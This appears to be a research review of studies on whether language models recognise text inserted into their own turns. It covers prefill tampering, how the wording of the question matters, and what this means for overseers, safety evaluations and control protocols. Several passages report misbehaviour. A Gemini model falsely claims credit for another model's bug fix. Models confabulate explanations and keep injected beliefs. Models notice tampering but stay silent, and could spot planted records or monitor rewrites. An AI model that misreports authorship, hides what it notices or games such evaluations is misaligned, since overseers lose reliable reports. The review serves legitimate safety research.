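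When the text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 detected 34% of inserted reasoning, 35% of inserted openings and 9% of inserted earlier replies. It never flagged its own untouched text as inserted, so its balanced accuracy was about 68% for openings and 55% for earlier replies.

Opus had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for the chosen option, so the low detection rates do not show that it fails to recognise other models' writing. "Not me" was still the right answer, because Opus had not produced the text in that conversation.

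Detection also depended on how the question was worded. In a comparison of four wordings, Opus had a balanced accuracy of 72% on inserted reasoning with the standard question, which required an immediate answer. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it could reason first and to 86% when the question described the signs of insertion. When the question did not mention tampering, accuracy fell below the standard result in every test.

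### Style and preference have different effects

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. They estimated how much the new wording and an opposing preference each multiplied the odds of detection and of resistance.

| Model | Detection, another model's wording | Detection, opposing preference | Resistance, another model's wording | Resistance, opposing preference |
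|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

A value of 1 means no effect. If Opus detected 20% of insertions in its own wording, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to about 54%. For the Claude models, then, an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether they call a text foreign, while an unwelcome opinion mainly affects whether they go along with it. Gemini's detection did not depend on wording at all. (Haiku's 1.7 is not statistically significant, and a second analysis puts Opus's 1.6 close to 1.)

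A model can therefore resist a text without denying that it wrote it. In about a quarter of the trials with inserted reasoning, Opus returned to its usual preference but still said that it had written everything. The gap between resistance and detection was wider on questions about ethics and on statements such as a wish for more power. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% to 87% there, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted answer its own mistake.

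The reasons Opus gave for its correct detections should be read with some caution. When reasoning had been inserted, 97% of these reasons mentioned an unusual format, mostly the visible tag that opens a block of thinking. The researchers had put the tag and the text in Opus's visible reply because outsiders could not write into its hidden reasoning. But the untouched replies they print as examples have the same tag, so the tag probably doesn't fully explain how Opus detected the insertions.

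### Two misleading cues

Wang and colleagues also tested longer, more realistic records, including attempts to fix bugs in real software. In these tests, a model could answer correctly without recognising its own writing.

One cue was a hidden formatting tag, a coded message number that the evaluation software added to GPT-5.2's replies when it reloaded saved conversations. The software's viewer didn't show the tag, but it was in the text given to the model under test. Opus 4.5 cited the tag as proof that the messages were not its own, writing that it would not insert hidden tracking data. Removing the tags lowered Opus's attribution rate on chats from 34% to 10%, but raised it by about eight points on the bug fixes.

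The other cue was whether a bug fix succeeded. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful fixes as their own than failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro took credit for a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, saying "I remember the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied having done most of its own successful work.

Accuracy also varied with the task and the wording of the question. With one wording, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on bug fixes and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Opus's accuracy on bug fixes fell to 52% when it had to give reasons first, although reasoning had helped it greatly with the preference questions.

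### Why the two studies differ

| | Napa and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, preference test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open reasoning models | Five closed and three open models |
| Content | Exam questions with correct answers | Everyday preferences |
| Inserted text | Edited or replaced reasoning | Arguments for one option |
| Question | Has somebody modified this reasoning? | Did you write all of this? |
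| Result | Mostly near chance | Opus 4.5 at 55% to 68%, higher with other questions |

The main results are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Napa and colleagues altered half of their traces, so their accuracy is comparable to balanced accuracy, and "modestly above chance" is not far from 55%.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the models. The three open models in the preference test almost never detected anything, which agrees with the results of Napa and colleagues. They may also have a strong habit of accepting whatever is in their own turn. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the inserted text in pirate dialect, Opus disowned 93% of it, while DeepSeek V3 accepted all of it. (The dialect may have drawn some models into role play, so this is only a rough test.)

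A model is probably also more likely to notice replaced reasoning when the content conflicts with its preferences, such as an argument for blockbusters given to a model that always prefers indie games. A correct solution to a mathematics problem would not create that conflict, even if another model wrote it. When the whole trace has been replaced, there is also no point where one author's text meets another's, so a model asked whether somebody has "modified" it may reasonably find nothing wrong.

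A lack of stylistic evidence is probably not the reason. The ReasonOps classifier could usually tell which model had written a trace, and frontier models can often name the lab behind a text, as *Frontier models need only one text* showed. The models that Napa and colleagues tested apparently did not use this evidence.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five open models read their own answers and each other's. Every model was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The paper also found that models could report when somebody had inserted text, but these reports depended on a different internal mechanism. A model's probabilities may therefore contain evidence of authorship that doesn't affect what it says when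 asked.

Settling the matter would require giving the same models both kinds of content and asking both questions. Outsiders can't do this with the best closed models because they can't write into the models' real reasoning. They also can't repeat the tests of inserted reasoning and openings on newer Claude models through Anthropic's service, which now rejects prefilled turns. The developers could run these tests.

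### A model's testimony as evidence

If an overseer shows Opus 4.5 a record and asks whether it wrote all of it, the answer "not me" is much stronger evidence than "me". In the preference test, Opus answered "not me" for 35% of inserted openings and none of its own. Even if the true rate for its own openings were 0.5%, that answer would multiply the odds of an insertion by 70. Opus answered "me" for all of its own text and 65% of the inserted openings, so that answer multiplies the odds by only 0.65. If the overseer initially put the probability of an insertion at 50%, it would fall to 39%. For an earlier reply, where Opus missed 91% of insertions, it would fall only to 48%.

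A "not me" from Opus 4.6 would mean far less, because it disowned much of its own work on the bug fixes. Where the text appears may also bias a model's answer. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most of the ten models it tested rarely said yes when shown a text and asked whether they had written it. A model can be biased towards saying yes when the text is in its own turn, as DeepSeek's acceptance of pirate dialect shows. Models may recognise text as their own partly by its position. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open models internally distinguish their own messages in a conversation from the rest.

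The wording of the question can also change the answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models on replies that somebody else had begun. When asked about intention, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of these replies, but they answered quite differently when asked about tampering.

A model can detect an odd word in its own answer and still explain it falsely. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. All 19 open models tested assigned lower probabilities to the tokens that followed, which shows that the substitution affected their predictions. The answers often became incoherent, and some remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been substituted. The explanations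 given instead included a typing error, the user's question and, in one case involving the word "scarf", an attempt by the model to be playful.

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers gave several models a false belief about which topic a user had requested. The models kept to the false topic even after a direct warning that somebody had tampered with them.

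Before relying on a model's answer, an overseer should therefore test that model on examples of the same kind whose source is known, some written by the model and some inserted, and word the question in several ways. The overseer should also check exactly what text the model receives, including anything the viewing software hides. Even then, an answer of "not me" is a reason to look at logs or signatures, which are still worth checking if the answer is "me". If the model's probabilities are available, a statistical test like the one by Radvand and colleagues uses what the model computes about a text more directly than asking the model does.

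### Evaluations that insert text

Many safety tests assume that a model will treat inserted text as its own. In some of these tests, researchers show a model a record in which it appears to have started something harmful, such as sabotaging research, and see whether it continues. If the model recognises that it did not write the record, a refusal may not show what it would do if it had started the harmful act itself.

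In a test of this kind with 500 synthetic records, Opus 4.5 said "not me" about 88% of them when asked. The researchers could not measure its false alarm rate because they had no genuine examples of Opus behaving that badly. Some of its answers may have been responses to the conduct in the records rather than to who wrote them. Still, 88% is high enough that a good score on such a test could partly reflect the model recognising that the text was inserted.

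A model may notice that a conversation has been tampered with and not mention it. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one reply in each of a fixed set of conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. But when asked directly how likely it was that somebody had inserted a particular reply, Opus 4.6 gave inserted replies a higher likelihood than original ones about 80% of the time. Opus hadn't written the original replies either, so this test measures whether it can tell that a reply doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing.

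The same problem affects control methods, which are meant to make a model safe to use even if it is working against its developers. In some of these methods, a weaker, trusted model rewrites parts of the stronger model's output. St. Amand and colleagues warn that the stronger model might notice the drop in quality, even if it can't recognise its own style.

Faithfulness tests that edit an open model's trace are more reliable, because the models studied by Napa and colleagues rarely noticed such edits. For any other model, evaluators need to measure how often it notices edits before relying on these tests. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, because a model that changes course without saying that the text isn't its own has still not treated it as a position it would hold.
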